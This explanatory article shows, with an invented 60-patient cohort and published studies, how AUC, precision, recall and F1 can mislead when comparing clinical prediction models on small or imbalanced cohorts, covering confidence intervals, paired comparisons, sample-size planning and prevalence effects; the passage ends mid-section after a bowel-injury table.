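# What AUC, precision, recall and F1 can show about the better model in small clinical cohorts

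## What a per-condition results table reports and what it claims

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient, such as a brain recording or a voice sample, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Researchers normally compare a new model with older ones on the same group of patients, called the cohort, and report the results in a table. In a per-condition evaluation, they measure each model's performance separately for each disease, usually with one table row per disease. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that work from speech, has rows for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria, a disorder of articulation. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) has rows for heart failure, dementia and other diagnoses, with columns for AUC, F1, precision and recall.

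Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, reviewed the classification and segmentation papers of MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80 percent of those papers set the top method's score in bold. Among the classification papers, 54.5 percent reported AUC, 41.5 percent F1, 35 percent recall and 19.5 percent precision. When the cohort has only a few dozen patients, one or two of them can determine which method gets the bold score. Whether that score supports the claim "our model is superior" depends on what it measures, how the researchers obtained it, and what they mean by superior.

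### Four counts and four scores

In an invented cohort of 60 patients, 12 have the condition (the positives) and 48 do not (the negatives). The prevalence, or share of positives, is 12/60 = 0.20. The cohort has class imbalance, meaning that its prevalence is far from one half.

Models A and B each give every patient a score between 0 and 1. A doctor needs a yes or a no, so scores above a chosen threshold count as positive. *A Sparse-Attention Deep Learning Model Integrating Heterogeneous Multimodal Features* (2026), on the severity of Parkinson's disease, used a threshold of 0.5 and also the threshold that gave the highest F1 in each part of the data. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2026) also chose its threshold by F1, but on validation patients, and then applied it to separate test patients. The separation matters because tuning a threshold on the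 same patients used for the final evaluation raises the reported F1.

Once the threshold is set, each patient falls into one of four groups. The counts of these groups make up the confusion matrix, from which precision, recall and F1 are calculated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): positives the model finds | 9 | 7 |
| False negatives (FN): positives it misses | 3 | 5 |
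| False positives (FP): false alarms | 7 | 2 |
| True negatives (TN): negatives it leaves alone | 41 | 46 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Precision | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of positives that the model finds. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the model's positive calls that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that lies closer to the smaller number:

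$$\text{Recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{Precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad F1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Model A identifies 9 of the 12 positives, so its recall is 0.75. It makes 16 positive calls in total, so its precision is 9/16, or 0.56. Model B makes fewer positive calls, and 7 of its 9 are correct. Precision, recall and F1 do not count true negatives. Specificity, the share of negatives that a model correctly classifies as negative, does count them, and it is 0.85 for A and 0.96 for B.

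AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of negatives wrongly classified as positive, at every threshold. As Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, AUC is also the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The invented cohort's 12 positives and 48 negatives form 576 pairs, of which Model A orders about 461 correctly and Model B about 484.

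A results table would show three of B's numbers in bold and one of A's. If one more positive patient among the 60 scored just below B's threshold, B would find 6 of 12, its F1 would fall to 12/20, or 0.60, and A's F1 would be the one in bold. B's AUC might not change, because a patient's score can cross the threshold without changing the patient's rank.

### Folds, means and the plus-minus sign

A model's score on the patients it learned from is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, but with 60 patients, setting aside a large share for testing leaves fewer to train on. Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. The researchers divide the cohort into, say, five folds of 12 patients, train a model on four folds (48 patients), and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with a new model each time until each fold has served once as the test set. They usually also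 stratify, keeping the prevalence about equal across folds, so with 12 positives each fold gets two or three.

*MambaPD* (2026), which detects Parkinson's disease from brain recordings (EEG), used five stratified folds, the same for every model. It computed each metric within each fold and reported the mean ± standard deviation across folds. It also kept both recording sessions of a Parkinson's patient in the same fold, because a model trained on a person's recordings may recognise the person instead of the disease. *CSBrain* (2025), another EEG model, reported an AUC of 0.9956 for depression, using recordings from 34 patients and 30 controls split into 7,143 five-second segments. Four decimal places may suit thousands of segments, but these segments come from only 64 people.

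The standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its mean. Suppose the five folds of the invented cohort hold 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 positives, and Model A finds 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of them. The recalls per fold are 1.00, 0.67, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.73 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the table cell reads 0.73 ± 0.25. Pooling all 12 positives gives a recall of 9/12, or 0.75, which differs from the mean over folds because that mean gives a fold with two positives the same weight as a fold with three. A fold with two positives can only produce a recall of 0, 0.5 or 1.

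The plus-minus sign means different things in different papers. In *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, it shows the spread over five training runs with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The patients are the same in every run. Christodoulou and colleagues found standard deviations across folds, standard deviations across training configurations, and others whose source they could not determine.

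None of these is the standard error, which measures how much a reported score would vary if someone repeated the study on new patients. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains how it differs from the standard deviation, using blood sugar in 36 people as an example. Their mean is 106 mg/dL, and the standard deviation is 30, which describes how much people differ from one another. The standard error of the mean is 30/√36, or 5, which describes how much the mean would vary between groups of 36. Habibzadeh checked this by simulating 10,000 such groups, whose means had a standard deviation of 5.01.

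Dividing 0.25 by the square root of five doesn't give a reliable standard error for Model A's recall, because the formula assumes independent measurements and the folds share training patients. Recall also differs from blood sugar, which can be measured in each person. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) classes recall, F1 and AUC as sample-level metrics, which exist only for a group, so their variability comes from drawing whole new groups.

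A confidence interval expresses this variability as a range meant to contain the true value. For a mean, it commonly extends two standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 96 to 116 in the blood sugar example. Its coverage is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the sampling were repeated many times, and for a 95 percent interval that share should be 95 in 100. The width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. In a large study of clinical records, *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.856 for heart failure within two years, with an interval from 0.849 to 0.863. In a much smaller study, *SpeechDx* reports twelve AUCs for Alzheimer's disease, of which the best is 0.75, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.89,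 and the second best is 0.74.

The most useful interval for comparing two models is the one around the difference between their scores. *A Compact Stance-Indexed Anterior-Posterior COP Representation for Parkinson's Disease Classification* (2026) compared a set of 35 walking measurements with a compact set of 10. The larger set had the higher AUC (0.908 against 0.894), and the compact set had the higher specificity (0.861 against 0.806). The interval for the AUC difference ran from −0.015 to 0.043. It includes zero, so the data are consistent with a small advantage for either set, and the paper does not call either one better overall.

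### Four meanings of "better"

An author who writes that B outperforms A based on B's three bold numbers may be making any of four claims, each of which requires different evidence.

The most modest claim is that B did better on these 60 patients, which can be checked by counting from the confusion matrix. B had the higher F1 and A had the higher recall, and neither fact depends on a statistical test. This claim also matters least, because these patients already have their diagnosis.

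A hospital that wants to buy one of the two models instead needs to know whether B, as a trained model, will do better on future patients. A trained model is one fitted predictor whose parameters no longer change. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives the example of a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company builds one classifier into the instrument, so only that classifier's accuracy matters. The right evidence comes from testing both models on the same patients (a paired comparison), whose data was not used to train either model, and reporting an interval around the difference in performance.

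Cross-validation on the 60 patients trains five versions of A and five of B, each on 48 patients, and the table averages their results. A hospital would receive a version trained on all 60, which cross-validation cannot test because no unused patients remain. Dietterich concludes that with a small data set and no separate test set, nobody can directly answer the question about the trained model, so researchers ask instead about the method that produced it.

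That method is the learning procedure, the recipe that turns data into a trained model. Dietterich's example here is a mail program that learns each user's junk mail. The company ships the recipe and every customer ends up with a different filter, so it needs the recipe that usually gives good filters. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, put the distinction into a formula. Write $\mathcal{R}^*(g)$ for the expected error of one trained model $g$ on the whole population. The quality of a learning procedure $F$ is then the average of that error over all the models it might have produced:

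$$\mathcal{R}^*_{n}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{D,\,\xi}\big[\mathcal{R}^*\big(F(D,\xi)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a random training set of $n$ patients and $\xi$ is the randomness in training, such as starting values. Tuning is also part of the procedure if it uses only training data. If B's developers tried 40 settings and A's developers tried two, the comparison is between two procedures that include those searches.

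A claim about training procedures needs evidence from training repeatedly on different patients and testing on others, which cross-validation does roughly. Dietterich lists four sources of chance that a good comparison must allow for: which patients are in the test set, which are in the training set, randomness in the training itself, and wrong labels. Running five random seeds on fixed splits addresses only the randomness in training. The result also applies only to the training size tested. If B's procedure wins with 48 patients, expecting it to win at other sizes assumes that the gap between the procedures changes slowly with training size.

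The most ambitious claim is that B is better in the clinic. Here even a perfectly measured AUC falls short, because doctors act on calls and the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Van Calster and colleagues ask for external validation, meaning a test on patients from another place, period or setting where the model might be used, and for a measure that weighs the errors. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria. It does not reliably reward correct probabilities, and it mixes statistical performance with usefulness without accounting for the costs of errors. For usefulness they recommend net benefit:

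$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

$N$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the threshold, which doctors should set by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the benefit of finding a case. Van Calster and colleagues cite a threshold of 10 percent for an ovarian tumour model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer patient who gets the right operation.

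If the calls in the invented cohort came from a threshold of 10 percent, A's net benefit would be 0.137 and B's 0.113. Treating all 60 patients without a model would give 0.111, so B would add almost nothing. If the same calls came from a threshold of 50 percent, where a false alarm counts as much as a found case, B would lead by 0.083 to 0.033. A finds two more patients than B but raises five more false alarms, so A is the better choice if finding one more patient matters more than avoiding two and a half false alarms, and the results table doesn't give that relative value.

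Some researchers make no claim about clinical usefulness. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026), on detecting Parkinson's disease from walking, used AUC as its main metric because nobody had defined a clinical threshold or the prevalence among the intended patients. It made no such claim because it studied validation performance and had no model ready for use.

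## Sampling theory of scores based on few patients

Statisticians estimate a score's standard error from a single cohort, since they can't repeat the study on thousands of new ones. The estimates below assume one trained model and independent patients. A cross-validated table doesn't meet the first assumption, because five versions of the model scored the 60 patients. The formulas omit the variation from training on different people, so they usually understate the uncertainty about a learning procedure. They are still useful as a minimum, because cross-validation doesn't make a lead trustworthy if it is too small to trust under these formulas.

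### Recall depends on the positives alone

Model A finds 9 of the 12 positives. Treat each positive as a draw that comes out "found" with probability $p$, the model's true recall. One draw has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the number found among $n$ independent positives has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number found by $n$ turns it into a share and divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error of recall is therefore

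$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ counts only positives, so the number of negatives does not affect the standard error of recall. Substituting A's observed recall of 0.75 for $p$ gives a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/12), or 0.125. For specificity, $n$ is the 48 negatives. A classifies 41 of them correctly, so the standard error is 0.051. Halving the standard error of recall would take 48 positives, or 240 patients at a prevalence of 20 percent.

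The textbook interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For A's recall it runs from 0.505 to 0.995. The method has a serious weakness in small samples because it calculates the variance from the estimate itself. If a model found all 12 positives, the estimated variance would be zero and the interval would run from 1 to 1, even though 12 patients leave considerable uncertainty about recall.

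The Wilson interval avoids this by trying out every possible true recall. It keeps each value of $p$ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that $p$ instead of from the estimate. Solving for the two end points gives a formula that Anglin (2026) sets out, in an equivalent form, in a paper on classifiers of social-science texts, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*:

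$$\frac{x+\dfrac{z^2}{2}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{x(n-x)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4}}}{n+z^2}$$

Here $x$ is the number of positives found and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, so $z^2$ is 3.84. For Model A the centre is (9 + 1.92)/15.84, or 0.69, and the half-width is 0.22, so the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.91. The centre is below the observed recall of 0.75 because the formula in effect adds almost four positives to the cohort, half of them found and half missed. A model that found all 12 positives would get an interval from 0.76 to 1.

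The choice of confidence interval formula matters most in cohorts of a few dozen. In Anglin's example of a recall of 0.88 measured on 300 positives, the Wald interval is 0.843 to 0.917 and the Wilson interval is 0.838 to 0.912. With 30 positives, the Wald interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955. Two other common methods, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson, give 0.46 to 0.91 and 0.43 to 0.95 for Model A. In Anglin's simulations, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson all had better coverage than Wald.

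Model B finds 7 of the 12 positives, and the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 0.32 to 0.81. If model A's true recall is 0.75, it would by chance do no better than B, finding seven or fewer of 12 positives, in about 16 percent of cohorts.

### Precision has a changing denominator

Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are right, 9 of 16 for A and 7 of 9 for B. Researchers can fix the denominator of recall by choosing how many positives to enrol, but they can't choose how many positive calls a model will make. If the rates in the table are the true ones, A's number of positive calls has a standard deviation of 2.9 across repeated cohorts and would mostly fall between 10 and 22. B's would mostly fall between 5 and 13.

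Statisticians usually treat the number of positive calls as fixed when they estimate precision. The number of correct calls among 16 is then binomial, like the number of positives found, as long as the study has the same proportion of positive patients as the clinic, because precision changes with prevalence. The Wilson interval runs from 0.33 to 0.77 for A's precision of 0.56 and from 0.45 to 0.94 for B's 0.78.

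B has the higher precision, but its interval is wider because it makes fewer positive calls. The number of positive patients also limits the evidence on precision, though less directly. A model can make at most 12 correct positive calls in this cohort, so the precision of any model with few false alarms is estimated from about a dozen calls or fewer. Estimating A's precision to within ±0.05 would require about 380 positive calls, which A would make in about 1,420 patients. B would need only about 270 calls, but it makes them less often, so the study would need about 1,770 patients.

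Precision can be undefined in a cross-validation fold. In a fold with 2 positives and 10 negatives, a model with B's error rates makes no positive calls about 11 percent of the time, so its precision is zero divided by zero. The software then substitutes a number, often 0, which is included in the mean and standard deviation.

### F1 is not a simple proportion

*Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) writes the F1 formula with its numerator and denominator halved, which for Model A gives 9/14. The 14 comes from 19 patients, 9 true positives and 10 errors that each count as half, so the fraction does not represent 9 successes in 14 trials. Anglin therefore warns that the Wald and Wilson formulas don't apply to F1, and uses the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new cohorts. A computer draws 60 patients at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and calculates F1. It does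 this at least a thousand times and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

Redrawing cohorts works poorly when a score depends on few patients, because the new cohorts can contain only the original patients. Anglin's remedy adds one or two invented patients to each cell of the confusion matrix before redrawing. With one added to each cell, A's F1 falls from 0.64 to 0.63 and B's from 0.67 to 0.64, so even this mild correction removes about two-thirds of the gap between them.

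There is also an exact route from F1 back to a proportion. Leave out the true negatives, which F1 ignores anyway, and let $s$ be the share of the remaining patients who are true positives. For A, $s$ is 9/19. Given those 19 patients, the number of true positives is binomial, and a little algebra gives

$$F1=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

F1 increases with $s$, so converting the end points of an interval for $s$ gives an interval for F1. For A, the Wilson interval for 9 out of 19 runs from 0.27 to 0.68, which gives an F1 between 0.43 and 0.81. For B, with 7 out of 14, F1 lies between 0.42 and 0.85. Both F1 intervals are about 0.4 wide, while B's lead in F1 is 0.02.

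### AUC has 576 pairs but only 12 positives

A orders 461 of 576 pairs correctly, but these pairs carry less information about AUC than 576 independent pairs would. Each positive appears in 48 pairs, and a single positive with an unusually low score can put most of them in the wrong order. The standard error is therefore larger than the √(0.8 × 0.2/576), or 0.017, that independent pairs would give.

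Hanley and McNeil (1982) worked out how to allow for this overlap in a paper for radiologists, *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. With $\theta$ for the true AUC and $n_P$ and $n_N$ for the numbers of positives and negatives, their formula is

$$SE(\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_P-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_N-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_P\,n_N}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly changes between several plausible distributions. They recommended the negative exponential, which gives simple expressions and, for an AUC of 0.80 or more, slightly cautious answers:

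$$Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

For an AUC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. With 12 positives and 48 negatives, the three terms in the numerator are 0.16, 0.29 and 3.34. Their sum divided by 576 is 0.0066, and the square root is 0.081. Model A's interval therefore extends about 0.16 either way, from 0.64 to 0.96.

Van Calster and colleagues tested their ovarian tumour model on a much larger group of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and found an AUC of 0.91 with a bootstrap interval from 0.89 to 0.93. The Hanley-McNeil formula also works here, giving the same interval to two decimals.

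With 12 positives, the symmetric interval is doubtful. Hanley and McNeil suggest calculating how many independent pairs would give the same standard error. For Model A this is about 24, so its 576 overlapping pairs carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. Hanley and McNeil advise against a symmetric interval when fewer than five of the independent pairs are expected to be wrongly ordered, and here the expected number is 4.9. Applying the Wilson formula to 24 pairs gives an interval from about 0.61 to 0.91.

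### Why more negatives barely help

The third term in the numerator accounts for 88 percent of the variance of A's AUC. Divided by $n_P n_N$, it is roughly $(Q_2-\theta^2)/n_P$, which doesn't depend on the number of negatives. With 12 positives, the standard error therefore can't fall below √(0.0711/12), or 0.077, however many negatives the cohort has. The table gives the standard error of an AUC of 0.80 for several cohorts.

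| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 0.081 |
| 12 | 60 | 0.080 |
| 12 | 480 | 0.077 |
| 24 | 48 | 0.060 |
| 48 | 48 | 0.045 |

Twelve more positives do far more than 432 more negatives.

A very large data set can therefore still give an imprecise AUC if it has few positives. *AnyECG* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recognise diseases from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and reported its AUC for hundreds of diagnoses. For Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, the AUC was 0.80, based on 14 positives and 208,002 negatives. The formula gives a standard error of 0.071 and an interval from 0.66 to 0.94. With the same 14 positives and only 48 negatives, the standard error would be 0.076, so the other 207,954 negatives reduced it by 0.005.

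With 14 positives, the AUC of a model that ranked patients at random would have a standard error of about 0.077, and 0.80 is almost four standard errors above 0.5. The electrocardiograms therefore probably carry some signal for Huntington's disease, but 14 positives are too few to determine whether the AUC is nearer 0.70 or 0.90.

Even this interval may be too narrow. For Parkinson's disease, the same table lists 1,874 positives and an AUC of 0.76, for which the formula gives 0.75 to 0.77. Li and colleagues report 0.723 to 0.797, about three times as wide. Their interval may be wider because several recordings came from the same patient, leaving fewer than 1,874 independent positives, or because it was computed on a smaller test set. Anglin found the first problem where several texts shared an author, and intervals there were accurate only after correcting for the effective sample size.

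In the most extreme cases, a diagnosis has only one positive patient. Q fever, a bacterial infection, is an example, with an AUC of 0.75. With one positive, the AUC is the share of negatives who score below that patient. A useless model ranks the patient at random, so it has a 35 percent chance of an AUC of at least 0.65, the level that Li and colleagues required for a diagnosis to enter the table.

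### The standard error of a lead

Model B's AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of 0.075. Comparing the confidence intervals of A and B by eye would be misleading, because both models scored the same patients. If the cohort includes several positives with very mild symptoms, both AUCs fall, but the gap between them may barely change. The gap is therefore usually less uncertain than it would be if the models had scored different patients.

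The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance equals the correlation $r$ between the two AUCs, meaning how closely they move together across repeated cohorts, multiplied by both standard errors. So

$$SE(\theta_B-\theta_A)=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If the models had scored different patients, $r$ would be 0 and the standard error of the lead would be 0.110. With $r = 0.5$, the variance of the lead is 0.0066 + 0.0056 − 0.0061 = 0.0061, so the standard error is 0.078. B's lead of 0.04 is about half a standard error. Its 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.19, so the data are consistent with either model being clearly better and with no difference. Two equally good models would show a gap of at least 0.04 in either direction in about six out of ten such cohorts.

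Raising the correlation to 0.8 reduces the standard error to 0.050, but the interval still runs from −0.06 to 0.14. The interval for a lead of 0.04 would exclude zero only if the correlation were about 0.97 or higher, which requires two models that rank the patients almost identically.

Researchers who have the scores of both models can estimate the correlation between the AUCs instead of guessing it. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), supplied a table that converts the correlation between the two sets of ratings into the correlation between the two AUCs. *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* later introduced a method, now usually called DeLong's test, that estimates the covariance directly from the scores without assuming that they follow a bell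 curve. Both methods need each patient's score from each model, which a results table with only means and standard deviations doesn't contain.

Pairing the models' results by patient also shows how few patients decide a difference in recall, because only the positives that one model finds and the other misses count. If A found all seven of B's positives and two more, the comparison would depend on two patients, and two equally good models would split them two to nothing, in one direction or the other, half the time. At the other extreme, with as little overlap as possible among the 12 positives, A would find five that B misses and B would find three that A misses. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 73 percent of the time. However much the models overlap, A's higher recall is not convincing evidence that it is better at finding positives.

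### How many patients a real difference needs

The same formulas can also be used to find how large a cohort must be to detect a worthwhile difference. Suppose B's true AUC is 0.85 and A's is 0.80. A significance test with a Type I error rate of 5 percent declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Researchers commonly want a power of 80 percent, meaning that the test should detect the difference in 80 of 100 studies. The true gap must then be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Detecting a gain of 0.05 therefore requires a standard error of at most 0.018, less than a quarter of the 0.078 in the invented cohort.

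With four negatives for every positive, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives the following approximate numbers.

| Correlation between the AUCs | Standard error of B's lead in the 60-patient cohort | Positives needed to detect a gain from 0.80 to 0.85 | Patients needed at 20 percent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 440 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 0.8 | 0.050 | 90 | 450 |

The row for a correlation of 0 also applies to two models tested on separate groups, but each group would need to be that large. Hanley and McNeil's table for that case lists 463 positives and 463 negatives per model to detect a gain from 0.80 to 0.85, using a more lenient one-sided test. They note that such numbers don't suit models tested on the same patients, for whom a paired analysis is much more powerful.

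Extra negatives don't help a small study much here either. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of them would lower the requirement only from about 220 positives to about 205. With 12 positives, the gain needed for reliable detection would be about 2.8 × 0.078, or 0.22, but Model A's AUC is only 0.20 below a perfect score. The normal approximation is rough that close to 1, but a study of this size could easily fail to detect the advantage of even a nearly perfect competitor.

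Failing to find a difference in a small study is therefore weak evidence that none exists, as Hanley and McNeil pointed out in 1982. The 60 patients give no good reason to call B superior or to call the two models equal.

### Published sample-size rules

Medical statisticians have turned similar formulas into guidance for external validation, where the aim is to measure a single finished model precisely. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend enough patients to make the 95 percent interval around the AUC no more than 0.1 wide, which requires a standard error of at most 0.0255. They use a formula by the statistician Robert Newcombe, with $C$ for the AUC, $N$ for the number of patients and $\phi$ for the prevalence:

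$$SE(C)\approx\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)\left[1+\left(\frac N2-1\right)\left(\frac{1-C}{2-C}+\frac{C}{1+C}\right)\right]}{N^2\,\phi(1-\phi)}}$$

Measuring an AUC of 0.80 to within 0.05 at a prevalence of 20 percent requires about 470 patients, 94 of them positive, under Newcombe's formula, and about 600 patients, 120 of them positive, under the Hanley-McNeil formula. Newcombe's version replaces each class size in the numerator with $N/2$, which makes an unbalanced cohort look a little more informative. For the invented cohort, it gives a standard error of 0.072 instead of 0.081. Under either formula, the required number of positives is roughly eight to ten times the number in that cohort.

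AUC is rarely the measure that needs the most patients. Riley and colleagues calculated sample sizes for validating a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assuming an AUC of 0.77 and a prevalence of 43 percent. Estimating the AUC required 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorated. Estimating calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often patients deteriorate, required 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorated. To show what happens with fewer, they simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, in which the model's probabilities were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5 percent, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to about 30 percent.

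An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. Riley and colleagues accept it as a starting point but object that it doesn't account for the model or the clinical setting, and that how precise an estimate is also depends partly on how widely the predicted probabilities are spread. In the covid example, 100 events would have been about a quarter of the number needed. A single replacement rule is unlikely to work for every metric and method. In tests on medical images, André and colleagues found that a reliable interval required anywhere from a few dozen cases to several thousand.

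Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) extended the guidance to scores that depend on a threshold, in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*. In their examples, these scores required fewer patients than calibration, and they advise using the new formulas alongside the earlier ones. Recall is the simplest case. By the binomial formula, measuring a recall of 0.75 to within 0.10 takes about 73 positives, or 360 patients at a prevalence of 20 percent. Measuring it to within 0.05 takes about 290 positives, or 1,440 patients.

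All of these calculations start from a guess about how well the model performs, usually taken from an earlier study. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, object that the earlier study also had a limited sample, so a single fixed value hides the uncertainty in the guess. In the invented cohort, at a correlation of 0.5, detecting a gain of 0.05 takes about 260 positives if Model A's true AUC is 0.75, and about 170 if it is 0.85. A pilot study with 12 positives is too small to distinguish these two cases. Riley and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with an AUC 0.05 higher and 0.05 lower, and a cautious team would plan for the largest resulting sample size.

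Many clinical cohorts already exist and cannot be enlarged. For these, Riley and colleagues recommend running the formulas with the fixed sample size to see how wide the intervals will be. For the invented cohort, this takes only the two patient counts and a guessed AUC of 0.80, so a research team could know before training any model that its AUC would be uncertain by about 0.16 either way.

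## How class imbalance makes precision, recall, F1 and AUC disagree

A larger cohort would narrow all of these intervals, but which model has the higher F1 would still depend on the share of patients who have the condition. Model B has the higher F1 when that share is 20 percent. If it were 50 percent, Model A would have the higher F1, even with each model's recall and specificity unchanged. Researchers often set this share themselves when they decide whom to recruit.

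### Precision follows from recall, specificity and prevalence

Suppose a study has $N$ patients and a prevalence of $\phi$. The model finds a share of the $\phi N$ positives equal to its recall. It raises false alarms on a share of the $(1-\phi)N$ negatives equal to one minus its specificity. Dividing the correct positive calls by all positive calls cancels $N$ and gives

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\text{Recall}\times\phi}{\text{Recall}\times\phi+(1-\text{Specificity})(1-\phi)}$$

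At a prevalence of 5 percent, 1,000 patients include 50 positives and 950 negatives. Model A correctly flags about 38 of the positives and wrongly flags about 139 of the negatives, so its precision is 0.21, compared with 0.56 in the invented cohort. The table shows the same calculation for both models at three prevalences.

| | 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Model A | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
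| Precision, Model B | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| F1, Model A | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| F1, Model B | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

F1 weights misses and false alarms equally. False alarms have more effect on F1 when positives are rare, which favors B because it raises fewer of them, and misses have more effect when positives are common, which favors A because it misses fewer. In 100 patients at 50 percent prevalence, A would miss about 13 positives and raise 7 false alarms, while B would miss 21 and raise 2. The two models have equal F1 at a prevalence of about 24 percent. Replacing three negatives in the cohort of 60 with three positives would put A's F1 ahead, 0.686 to 0.683, if both models kept their recall and specificity.

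B's precision is higher at every prevalence because its ratio of recall to the share of negatives wrongly called positive is 14, compared with 5.1 for A. Precision depends only on that ratio and the prevalence. AUC doesn't change with prevalence, since it compares one positive with one negative at a time.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) uses constructed data to show that accuracy, precision and F1 change with prevalence when recall and specificity stay fixed, but balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, does not. In the invented cohort, B has the higher accuracy (the share of all calls that are right), at 0.88 to A's 0.83. At 50 percent prevalence, A would have the higher accuracy, at 0.80 to B's 0.77. These are also their balanced accuracies at any prevalence.

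### Cohorts with equal numbers of patients and healthy controls

Small studies often recruit about as many healthy controls as patients, as in CSBrain's depression data. This is a sensible use of a limited budget because it can give a more precise AUC from the same number of participants. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.058 with 30 positives and 30 negatives, compared with 0.081 with 12 positives and 48 negatives.

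Precision and F1 measured on a balanced cohort describe a population in which half the people are ill. A paper on such a cohort would report a precision of 0.84 for Model A and rank it above Model B by F1. In a clinic with a prevalence of 5 percent, about four out of five of Model A's positive calls would be wrong, and Model B would have the higher F1.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested the formula outside medicine by running one detector on three pools of data. In two pools, where 100 and 82 percent of the cases were positive, the detector's precision averaged 0.955. In the third pool, where 10.5 percent were positive, the formula predicted a precision of 0.177 and the measured precision was 0.183. The prediction used the recall measured in that same pool, so the result shows that the arithmetic works but not that recall stays the same across populations.

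That assumption can fail badly for specificity. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that look for bowel injury in CT scans of trauma patients. Only 2.3 percent of the 3,147 patients in the training data had the injury, so the researchers assembled a test set of 100 patients, 42 of them positive. Two of the models, MedCLIP and Team Oxygen, had the same AUC. MedCLIP is a general model trained on medical images and text but not on this task, while Team Oxygen is a combination of models that won a competition on it. The last row of the table applies the prevalence formula to their published recall and specificity.

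| | MedCLIP | Team Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| F1 in the test set (42 percent positive) | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| F1 recalculated for 2.3 percent positive | 0.06 | 0.12 |

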